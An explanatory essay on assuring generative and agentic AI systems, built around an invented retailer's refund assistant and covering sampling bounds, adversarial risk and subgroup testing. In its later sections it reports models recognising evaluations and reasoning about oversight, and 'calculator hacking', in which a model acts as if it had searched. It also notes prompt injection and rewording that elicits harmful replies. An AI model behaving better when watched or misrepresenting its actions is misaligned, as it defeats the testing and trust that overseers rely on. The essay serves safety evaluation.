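# How to assure generative and agentic AI systems when testing cannot cover their outputs

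## What has to be assured, and a worked example

Assurance means using evidence and argument to give other people justified confidence in a stated claim about a system. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term began in accountancy and later spread to cyber security and quality management. Assurance is most useful when nobody can check everything a system might do before people start to rely on it, and AI systems built on language models are an extreme case. A generative AI system produces open-ended content, such as text or code, for a person to read or use, and it can write far more replies than anyone could read. In an agentic system, or agent, a language model chooses and takes actions through software tools over several steps, so a wrong output may move money before a person has seen it. *Mind the Gap*, a short Stanford paper on AI assurance, describes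 methods for assuring such systems as still in their infancy.

### Claims, evidence and tests

The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds or will hold. Strictly, then, we can assure only particular claims about a system, not the system itself. The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property for a stated period and under stated conditions. The claim must also limit the uncertainty about whether the property stays within those limits. "Our chatbot is safe" is not a claim in this sense, because it doesn't define "safe" or state any limits, period or conditions.

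Evidence is the data that supports the claim, and the standard's examples are the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. An argument then explains why the evidence bears on the claim and which assumptions it needs. An assurance case is a written, auditable argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The standard requires the argument to be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose a company tests its chatbot only on English messages and assumes that customers writing in Polish get equally good answers. If that assumption is false, the argument is unsound even if every test passed.

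Testing is therefore one source of evidence among several. In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, testing generates the evidence, evaluation interprets it, and assurance gives confidence. The UK government lists other techniques that can also provide evidence, including risk assessment, compliance audit and formal verification, which often relies on mathematical proof. Testers should also look for different things in different kinds of system. In the public-sector framework, tests of a rule-based program check that every rule is correct and complete, tests of a generative system concentrate on factual accuracy and harmful content, and tests of an agent include whether a human can actually override it. Testing the override means testing the system around the model, which is an important part of what has to be assured.

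### How text becomes action

A language model is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights adjusted by training. Developers first train it on huge quantities of text and then refine it with worked examples and feedback. When someone uses it, software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

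This loop does not choose from a list of approved sentences, so the output space, the set of all outputs a system could produce, is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. One test also doesn't establish what the model will write the next time it gets the same input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists inconsistent outputs from identical inputs among the known weaknesses of current systems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed on at least one of the five runs. Even with randomness set to zero, rounding in the arithmetic and the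 load on the servers can change an output.

To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in other software, often called scaffolding. The scaffolding sends the model its instructions, the conversation and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text, which may include a tool call, which is a request for other software to perform an action, such as refunding $38 on a given order. The scaffolding recognises the request, runs the tool with the permissions of some account, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. The model only produces text, so whether its request leads to a refund depends on conventional software, which engineers can inspect and test in the usual ways.

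Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) separates two properties of an agent that are easy to run together. In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the action space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. More precisely, it is the set of actions an agent is able and permitted to take. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue a goal, and it depends on the agent's instructions and on how far people are involved. IMDA describes four levels of involvement:

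- a person reviews and approves every action;
- agent and person work together, with approval at significant steps;
- the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount;
- the agent works alone, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

An agent's autonomy and its action space can vary separately. A debugging agent that can search and read any file as it sees fit, but cannot write to any, has considerable autonomy and a small action space. One that can browse the web and modify files, but needs a person to approve each step, has a larger action space and less autonomy. An engineer can determine the action space from the system's permissions, but a limit on autonomy that exists only in the agent's instructions holds only as long as the model follows them. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, similarly recommends enforcing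 human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt.

### The refund assistant

In this example, an online retailer puts an agent called the refund assistant on its customer support chat. The retailer and all the figures are invented. The assistant reads orders, writes replies and issues refunds. It handles 100,000 conversations a month. One in ten ends in a refund, at $30 on average, so it pays out about $300,000 in a normal month, or $10,000 a day.

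In the first design, which is quick to build, the developers let the assistant log in through an account that the human support staff already share. That account can open any customer's orders, change delivery addresses and refund any amount. The prompt tells the model to refund no more than $200 on an order without asking a colleague. That figure is realistic enough. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which presents a complaint-handling benchmark, sets a goodwill limit of $200 per case to approximate the authority of frontline staff. But in this design the limit exists only in the prompt, so if the model ignored it and issued a $5,000 refund, the account would allow it.

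The design does badly on IMDA's risk factors. The assistant can access personal data, change records and take actions that are hard to reverse, all of which raise the impact of a mistake. It also reads untrusted text, in this case customers' messages, which makes a mistake more likely. Cyber security agencies are stricter than IMDA. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by ASD's ACSC (Australia's cyber security centre) and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns against ever giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advises using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of its scenarios, which is close to the retailer's plan, an attacker compromises a component of a customer support agent with broad access, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Read strictly, that advice means the retailer should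 not build the refund assistant, whereas IMDA would allow it with bounded risks and human checkpoints. The retailer follows IMDA, so it has to show that the risks are in fact bounded.

An agent can fail without being attacked. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six tasks from the support desk of an e-commerce company. In one, a user asks the agent to issue a credit and confirm it to the customer, but no tool can issue credits. In another, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and a wrong reply promises the money or claims that Finance has the request. A third involves two customer accounts that look alike. One ticket contains a planted comment in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. Such text can become a prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that the model wrongly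 treats as an instruction. Most of these failures consist only of text. A false promise involves no tool call, so a limit on payments would not stop it.

### Measured and bounded claims

The retailer needs two kinds of claim, because it has to answer for what the assistant writes as well as for what it does.

A measured claim states how often outputs are wrong under stated use. For the refund assistant it might read: "In ordinary customer traffic over the next three months, with the model and the refund policy unchanged, at most 1 conversation in 100 contains a false statement about the policy; our confidence in this is 95%." This has all the parts that ISO/IEC/IEEE ask for. The evidence is a sample of conversations, each judged for false statements about the policy, and the sample size limits how low a rate the retailer can claim. Even if the claim is true, it allows up to 1,000 misinformed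 customers a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each error does, which the rate does not measure.

A bounded claim states the worst that any output can cause. An example is "The assistant cannot refund more than $200 on one order or more than $20,000 in one day." The evidence comes from the payment software, which refuses larger requests, so nobody needs to sample the model's replies. The claim would still hold if the model were confused, replaced or influenced by an attacker. It is false in the first design because the shared account has no limit. With only the $200 limit, one maximum refund in every conversation would cost $20 million a month. The daily limit caps the total at $600,000 in a 30-day month, twice the normal outlay.

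*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) refines this distinction. It sorts the results of checking methods into exact guarantees, counts on a named test suite, bounds on risk and mere descriptions, and warns against treating them as interchangeable. Exact guarantees can support bounded claims, while counts belong with measured claims. Risk bounds also belong with measured claims, despite their name, because they limit a probability. In Huang's study of telecom support agents, one rule is never to restore a phone line whose contract has ended according to the records. A gate that checks each tool call before execution could turn this rule into an exact guarantee, provided that every relevant call goes through the gate and the records do not change between the check and the action.

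Many rules cannot be bounded. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money. Software can enforce a daily cap on transfers exactly by adding up the amounts, but enforcing a ban on emailing personal data to outsiders requires judging whether a given text contains personal data, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong. Similarly, the retailer can enforce "at most $200" with arithmetic, but deciding whether "the reply describes the policy correctly" takes judgement. Gates also cannot make an action happen, as Huang points out, because they can only refuse calls. "Every customer who is owed a refund receives one" therefore has to remain a measured claim.

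Rabanser and colleagues score safety by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity when it does. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because, they argue, averaging would hide rare but catastrophic harm. In their customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, so a ceiling on refund amounts looks like a sensible early bound for the retailer.

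### Why a classifier is easier

Suppose the retailer also runs a classifier that sorts incoming messages into four queues: refunds, deliveries, accounts and other. Measurement can provide nearly all the assurance needed here. Staff can label 1,000 past messages and count how often the classifier disagrees with them. Their labels serve as ground truth, the independently established correct answers against which outputs are scored. With four queues, there are twelve possible kinds of error, and a table can show the rate of each. The labelled messages must resemble those the classifier will receive in future. Even without testing, though, the fixed list of queues means that the worst the classifier can do is send a message to the wrong one.

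A generative system has no such list, and often no ground truth either. Two good support workers would word an apology differently, and they might disagree on whether the customer deserves a goodwill payment. Somebody has to judge each reply. At scale, the judge is often a language model that scores another model's outputs (a model judge), and it makes errors of its own.

Some of an agent's actions do have a right answer, so software can check, for example, whether the right order got the right refund. *Counsel* (2026) describes tau-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark with 115 test tasks in its retail part. At the end of each conversation, the benchmark software compares the database with a known goal state and checks that the agent gave the customer any required confirmation. The answer key may be wrong, though. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the benchmark's original 50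 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, including faulty labels. An agent can also reach the correct final state in an unacceptable way. In one of the 456 runs that Huang examined, the agent read that a line's contract had ended, restored the line anyway and scored a success. The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 of those runs, and checking the agents' actions against the rules as well raised the number of flagged runs to 391.

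Agents mainly lack the built-in limit that a classifier has on its possible outputs, so somebody has to build one deliberately. Each tool result changes what the model reads next, so one early mistake can spread through the later steps, and an agent using an account with broad permissions can take actions that nobody thought to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

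### The order of the work

The retailer's team states its claims, measured and bounded, before it collects any evidence. It samples conversations to find out what error rate its tests can support. It then does subgroup testing, which means measuring the assistant's performance separately for different groups of people and comparing the results. It also adds guardrails, which are checks that inspect a model's inputs or outputs and can block or change them.

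Next the team limits what the assistant can do. It applies least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. It also installs an action monitor, a check outside the model that inspects each tool call before it runs and can block it. High-stakes actions wait at a checkpoint until a named person approves them. The team has to use these checkpoints sparingly because people pay less attention when they are asked to approve many requests, a problem called approval fatigue. The team then checks that the controls work, both before and after release. It can argue the assurance case only then, and it has to include an honest account of the residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

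## How much a finite number of tests can show

The retailer's measured claim rests on a sample of conversations, and a sceptic might doubt that any sample could be large enough. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of 200 tokens (about one long paragraph) can be any of (10^5)^200 = 10^1000 sequences. Running a billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^27 of them.

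But testers can estimate how often a system goes wrong without checking every possible output. A pollster can estimate a party's support by asking a thousand voters, and the precision depends on how many voters the pollster asks and hardly at all on how many there are. Suppose the retailer draws 1,000 real conversations at random and finds a false statement about the refund policy in ten of them. Its estimate is 1%, and the true rate probably lies between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The number of possible replies, 10^1000, does not enter the calculation. The model will almost never write most of them, and a random sample represents replies in proportion to how often the model writes them. The calculation is simple, but it requires a random sample of real use, which is much harder to get.

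### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose that the assistant fails in a proportion p of conversations and that the testers draw n conversations independently. Each goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty, which is what "95% confidence" means here. It does not mean that the rate is below 3/n with 95% probability, a claim that would also require a judgement about which rates were likely before the tests began.

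With the retailer's invented traffic of 100,000 conversations a month, the bound works out as follows.

| Tests, all clean | Failure rate still plausible | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |

300 clean conversations are enough to support the retailer's claim of at most 1 false statement in 100. Even after 3,000 clean conversations, the assistant could still be failing 100 times a month. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a million would take about three million clean tests, or two and a half years of traffic.

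Going from 95% to 99% confidence changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6, which requires about 50% more tests, whereas showing a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many. At 95% confidence, a single failure changes the 3 to about 4.7. The team must also count every run. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 tests has about a 5% chance of producing no failures. A team that does twenty such runs, changing the prompt between runs without affecting the failure rate, has a 64% chance of at least one with no failures.

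### The precedent of flight software

Engineers met this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight computers that may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission. Such a computer would run for an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Such a strict requirement can be reasonable for a large fleet. At a similar limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

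Both papers examined whether engineers could shorten testing by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures get fixed early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

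The retailer can tolerate far higher failure rates than an aircraft maker, and it can run thousands of simulated chats at once. Butler and Finelli grant that testers can demonstrate very high reliability in a system that handles few inputs and runs each test quickly. They add that somebody must also decide whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For open-ended replies, this is most of the work. If a reviewer needed two minutes per conversation (an invented figure), three million conversations would take 100,000 hours. A model judge would be faster, but the bound would then cover only the failures that the judge can detect.

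### When test traffic differs from real traffic

The 3/n bound applies to the population the tests came from. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

Suppose that 2% of the retailer's customers write in Polish and that no test is in Polish. However many English tests the system passes, it could still fail in every Polish conversation, which would mean 2,000 failures a month.

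Smaller differences, such as the wording of a request, matter too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts with the original wording, and about once in five with the most effective rewording. A test set with only the original wording would have missed nearly all of the risk.

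The best remedy so far is to test on real traffic. Researchers at OpenAI (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts on the same categories. Over all categories, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

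The worst forecast was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the software used to replay conversations and the software that served real users, rather than to changes in what users wrote. The retailer could replay its old support chats in the same way, but customers wrote those messages to human staff and may write differently to a machine.

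### When the system changes

A clean run also becomes weaker evidence when the system changes. A new model version, an edited prompt or a revised refund policy produces a different system, and the 3,000 clean conversations were with the old one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even a repair can make safety-critical software worse, because it can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much harm that fault may do. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure that stems from the repair.

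Language models call for at least as much caution, because one added sentence in the prompt can affect every reply. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so nobody could have estimated its rate from earlier models' behaviour. Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over one model's lifetime than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt during that time make the comparison hard to interpret. The retailer's claim is therefore conditional on the model and the policy staying unchanged. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the retailer may not know that this condition has failed.

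### Errors over many steps

An agent takes many steps in one task, so a success rate that looks good per step may be poor per task. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so nearly one task in five contains an error. Butler and Finelli use the same formula for a flight computer that processes a long series of inputs, where the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n and p is the probability of failure on each input. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agentic coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. With 200 steps at 99% each, the chance of an error-free run is 13%.

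The 18% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. If an agent errs on 1% of steps overall, the share of 20-step tasks with at least one error could be as low as 1%, when all the errors fall in the same few tasks, or as high as 20%, when no task has more than one. The 18% figure is near the top of this range. The formula gives only the probability of at least one error, not the damage that errors cause. An agent may misread an order at step 3 and act on the misreading for the next 17 steps, while other errors are harmless because the agent notices and corrects them.

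The retailer can avoid most of this by testing whole conversations. If steps fail independently, getting 99% of 20-step conversations right requires a step error rate of about 1 in 2,000, and showing that takes about 6,000 steps without an error. Three hundred conversations without an error support the same claim, with no assumption about how the steps depend on one another.

### Models that recognise a test

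Sampling theory also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. But a language model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. The capacity to recognise that it is being evaluated is called evaluation awareness.

To measure how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, against 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. A model that can spot a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, so they also examined the reasoning the model wrote while working. In 62–76% of samples from alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception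 and cheating, the model reasoned about how its work would be overseen, compared with 0.12% in real traffic. A monitoring model also judged that this reasoning influenced decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations.

This means that a traditional safety test can give a result that is too favourable, although it does not establish how far the measured failure rates were off. More tests of the same kind will not correct the error. If a model fails once in 100 real conversations but never when it suspects a test, three million tests that it recognises as tests will find no failures.

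Replaying real conversations helps here as well. Williams and colleagues found rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic on all three of their measures of awareness. Replay is harder with agents, because the tools must respond too and nobody wants to run an untested agent on live systems. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks, then asked a third model to pick the real transcript from a pair. At first, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. For the retailer, the equivalent is a copy of the order database with realistic customers instead of obvious placeholders.

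### Adversaries who choose the input

A random sample of ordinary traffic contains few attackers, and the attackers it does contain are last month's. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a simple bound that shows why a low average error rate offers no protection here. Suppose that a given use of the system comes from an adversary with probability α, that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guardrail with probability σ, and that each such output causes a loss of at least λ. Then the expected loss per use is at least

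α × σ × λ.

The bound holds because successful attacks alone contribute at least this much, and everything else contributes zero or more, provided that no loss is negative. The average error rate on ordinary traffic does not appear in the formula, so improving it does not lower the bound. Amer and colleagues point out that their theory assumes α, σ and λ and does not supply their values. The bound therefore shows which quantities the retailer has to find out, but it has no numerical value until somebody estimates all three.

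In an invented example, 1 conversation in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, 1 attempt in 5 succeeds, and each success costs the retailer $200. The expected loss is at least 4 cents per conversation, or $4,000 a month. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three attempts, and there is a 55% chance that it would contain no successful ones. So the retailer could easily see no successful fraud in testing and still lose money steadily.

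Unlike ordinary failure rates, α and σ can rise when people discover a weakness in the system. If a working trick spreads online, fraudsters might account for 5% of conversations (α) and succeed 90% of the time (σ). The formula then gives $900,000 a month, but the daily ceiling in the retailer's bounded claim would limit payments to $600,000. Without the ceiling on each order, λ could be $5,000.

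Attackers can also repeat a request many times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced its most likely reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. A support chat that allows unlimited new conversations lets an attacker try 1,000 times, which gives a 63% chance of success if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 per attempt.

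### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too harmful to tolerate even at rates that ordinary testing cannot detect. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Replaying one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. Several recent methods are meant to estimate such rates from smaller samples, but each relies on an assumption in place of some of the missing tests.

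Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that a query which has produced no harmful reply may still have a small probability of producing one. They call this the query's elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest values, so the method forecasts how high those values will go:

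1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it. The statistical theory of extreme values predicts such a line for many kinds of distribution.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. From 1,000 test queries, for example, one can forecast the worst query in 100,000.

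The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for warning of serious harm but would be a poor basis for a precise claim.

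The method relies on demanding assumptions, that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones and that adversaries do not adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and a line fitted to ten data points is unstable. In most of the misuse experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful text because repeated sampling would have taken too much computation, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many other words.

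Angell and colleagues address that last weakness with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, collect its replies, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model writes some harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original would, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing needs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights instead and estimate probabilities as low as 10^-9. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, their estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, even in nearly the worst of repeated runs. They tested the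 method on two small models, using events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. Both methods require access to the model's weights, and Yang and colleagues estimate the risk for one fixed prompt at a time.

Other researchers vary the inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes some 10 million ordinary tests. They also show that failures cluster. On one school maths problem whose names and numbers were varied, 82% of a model's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. By sampling more heavily where failures had already turned up, then correcting for the uneven sampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. However, the problems had known answers, and the method cannot direct the sampling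 until some failures have been found. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to analyse.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reaches the rare behaviour in steps, starting from milder behaviour. If 1 prompt in 10 produces a long reply, and 1 in 10 of those produces a very long one, then very long replies have a probability of 1 in 100. Researchers can repeat the step to reach rarer behaviour. The team needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, the method only works for behaviour that comes in degrees, as reply length does. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution built from random numbers, and the researchers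 say their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

If the retailer rents its model from a supplier, it cannot use the methods that need the weights, but it could still test more heavily where it expects failures. Suppose disputed refunds make up 2% of conversations. After 3,000 clean tests on disputes alone, at most about 2 failures a month can come from them. The other 98% of traffic needs its own tests, and 3,000 clean ones there still allow 98 failures a month. To claim a much lower total, the team would have to argue that ordinary conversations fail less often than disputes do, which is plausible but not shown by the tests. The more elaborate methods have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues warn that if the altered model neglects some of the ways a failure can happen, the estimate becomes unreliable, and the samples may not reveal this.

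### Checking at the moment of use

*Comment of Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena L. Glassman* (2024), a submission to the US standards institute NIST, argues more radically that some validation has to happen at "task time", when a person uses a particular output for a particular purpose. This is partly because there are so many possible inputs and outputs, and partly because the right output often depends on the user. One doctor may want a summary of a patient's history to identify chronic conditions, while another may want it to check for bad reactions to a new drug. A summary that works well for the first purpose could endanger the patient if used for the second. Doshi-Velez and Glassman think testing before release can give reason to distrust a system but not to trust it.

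That last point goes too far as a general statement, because a random sample of real use with no failures justifies some confidence, and the 3/n bound quantifies it. Their argument is stronger for general-purpose assistants, where nobody can predict what real use will involve. They accept that enough testing could establish trust in a narrow and repetitive use, such as summarising clinical notes for one hospital department. The refund assistant is closer to that case.

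A system with an acceptable failure rate will still give some customers wrong answers. Checking outputs at the moment of use can catch individual errors that no test sample would have contained. Doshi-Velez and Glassman compare this to an email program that marks a message as possible spam and leaves the decision to the reader. A system that answers questions could link to its sources, and one that summarises documents could show what it left out. They add that checking must be easy enough for people to actually do it.

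The refund assistant could display the relevant policy clause and order details beside each decision. This would give customers who are wrongly refused the means to object, but customers who are paid too much have no reason to object, and fraudsters are hoping for that error. The retailer therefore has to check payments itself before the money leaves.

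## Comparing groups of users when answers have no single correct version

The retailer's claim of at most 1 false statement in 100 conversations covers all its customers together. As before, 2% of conversations are in Polish. Suppose that 20% of these contain a false statement about the refund policy, compared with 0.5% of the others. The overall rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.89%, so the claim is true even though Polish-speaking customers get wrong information in one conversation in five. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) uses the same weighted average to argue that an overall audit of ordinary size provides no evidence about a small group.

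Subgroup testing can reveal such a gap. It is routine for classifiers, but with open-ended replies, testers often have no correct answers to score against and may not know which group each user belongs to.

### How it works for a classifier

Each message the retailer's classifier sorts has one right queue, so the team can establish whether error rates differ between language groups. After staff label messages from each group, the team counts, separately for each group, how many refund requests the classifier sends to the wrong queue and how many other messages it puts in the refund queue. If it misroutes 2% of the refund requests in English and 6% of those in Polish, Polish speakers wait longer for their money.

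Even with labels, a gap between groups may come from the test set. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as detectors of hate speech. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. When the researchers kept the sentence the same and changed only the group, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms on statements about Black people involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the test set included such sentences only for some groups. Much of the original gap therefore arose because some groups had harder sentences. Gaps in how much real hate speech the models missed mostly remained after the same check.

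### What free text lacks

A refund request can have more than one correct reply. Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp. One reply offers the refund at once, and another politely asks for a photo first. The policy allows both, so neither is an error. But if customers with English names usually get the first reply and customers with Polish names usually get the second, the groups are getting different service, and comparing error rates will not show it.

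Even when a benchmark supplies an official answer, experts sometimes reject it. *Evaluating Nuanced Bias in Large Language Model Free Response Answers* (Healey, Byrum and colleagues, 2024) used questions from a well-known bias benchmark. In one, a Catholic and a Hindu describe their religious ceremonies, and the question is which of them worships idols. The answer key names whichever person mentions praying around an image of a deity. The expert raters thought the right answer was "neither".

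The retailer also doesn't know every group a customer belongs to. It knows which language they write in, but not their ethnicity or whether they have a disability. It could guess ethnicity from names, but wrong guesses distort the comparison. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) explains that each guessed group contains members of several real groups, so the measured differences between groups shrink. Suppose the assistant fails 3% of one group and 2% of another equally large one, and the guesses are wrong for a fifth of each. The measured rates are 2.8% and 2.2%, so a gap of 1 percentage point appears as 0.6. With more than two groups, wrong guesses can also exaggerate a gap. If a language model does the guessing, it will decline to classify some names, and *Who Gets Counted?* predicts that these refusals will be more common for some groups than others.

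Adding the customer's address doesn't necessarily help. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) examined a standard method that infers race from surname and neighbourhood. The method tends to classify members of minorities as White if they live in wealthier and more educated areas, and it underestimated racial gaps.

A model can also respond to cues that nobody recorded, such as a customer's way of writing, which may reveal their background even if they never mention it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) gave ten models the same content in several varieties of English. The models associated African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives relevant to housing than they did Standard American English.

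### How many outputs a comparison needs

Assume for now that the retailer knows each customer's group and can score every reply correctly. To tell a failure rate p₁ from a failure rate p₂, it needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

outputs from each group. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For rates of 2% and 3%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 outputs per group, compared with the 300 that can support the overall 1% claim. With the misguessed names above, the rates to separate are 2.2% and 2.8%, and the number rises to about 10,600.

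Random sampling is inefficient for small groups. *Conformance as a Distribution* calculates that it takes 100 times as many samples to give a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of users as it would to audit that group alone. Polish speakers make up 2% of the retailer's users, so a random sample would need 190,000 conversations to include 3,800 in Polish. Software can recognise Polish, so the team can pick out those chats and have enough in about two months. The team cannot do this for a characteristic that it doesn't record.

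The number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Six attributes with four values each, such as age band, region and language, make 4⁶ = 4,096 groups. At 3,800 outputs per group, the retailer would need 15.6 million outputs, or 13 years of its assumed traffic, even if customers were spread evenly over the groups. If it tested each group at 95% confidence, it would also expect about 200 false alarms from a system that treated every group equally. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but require even larger samples.

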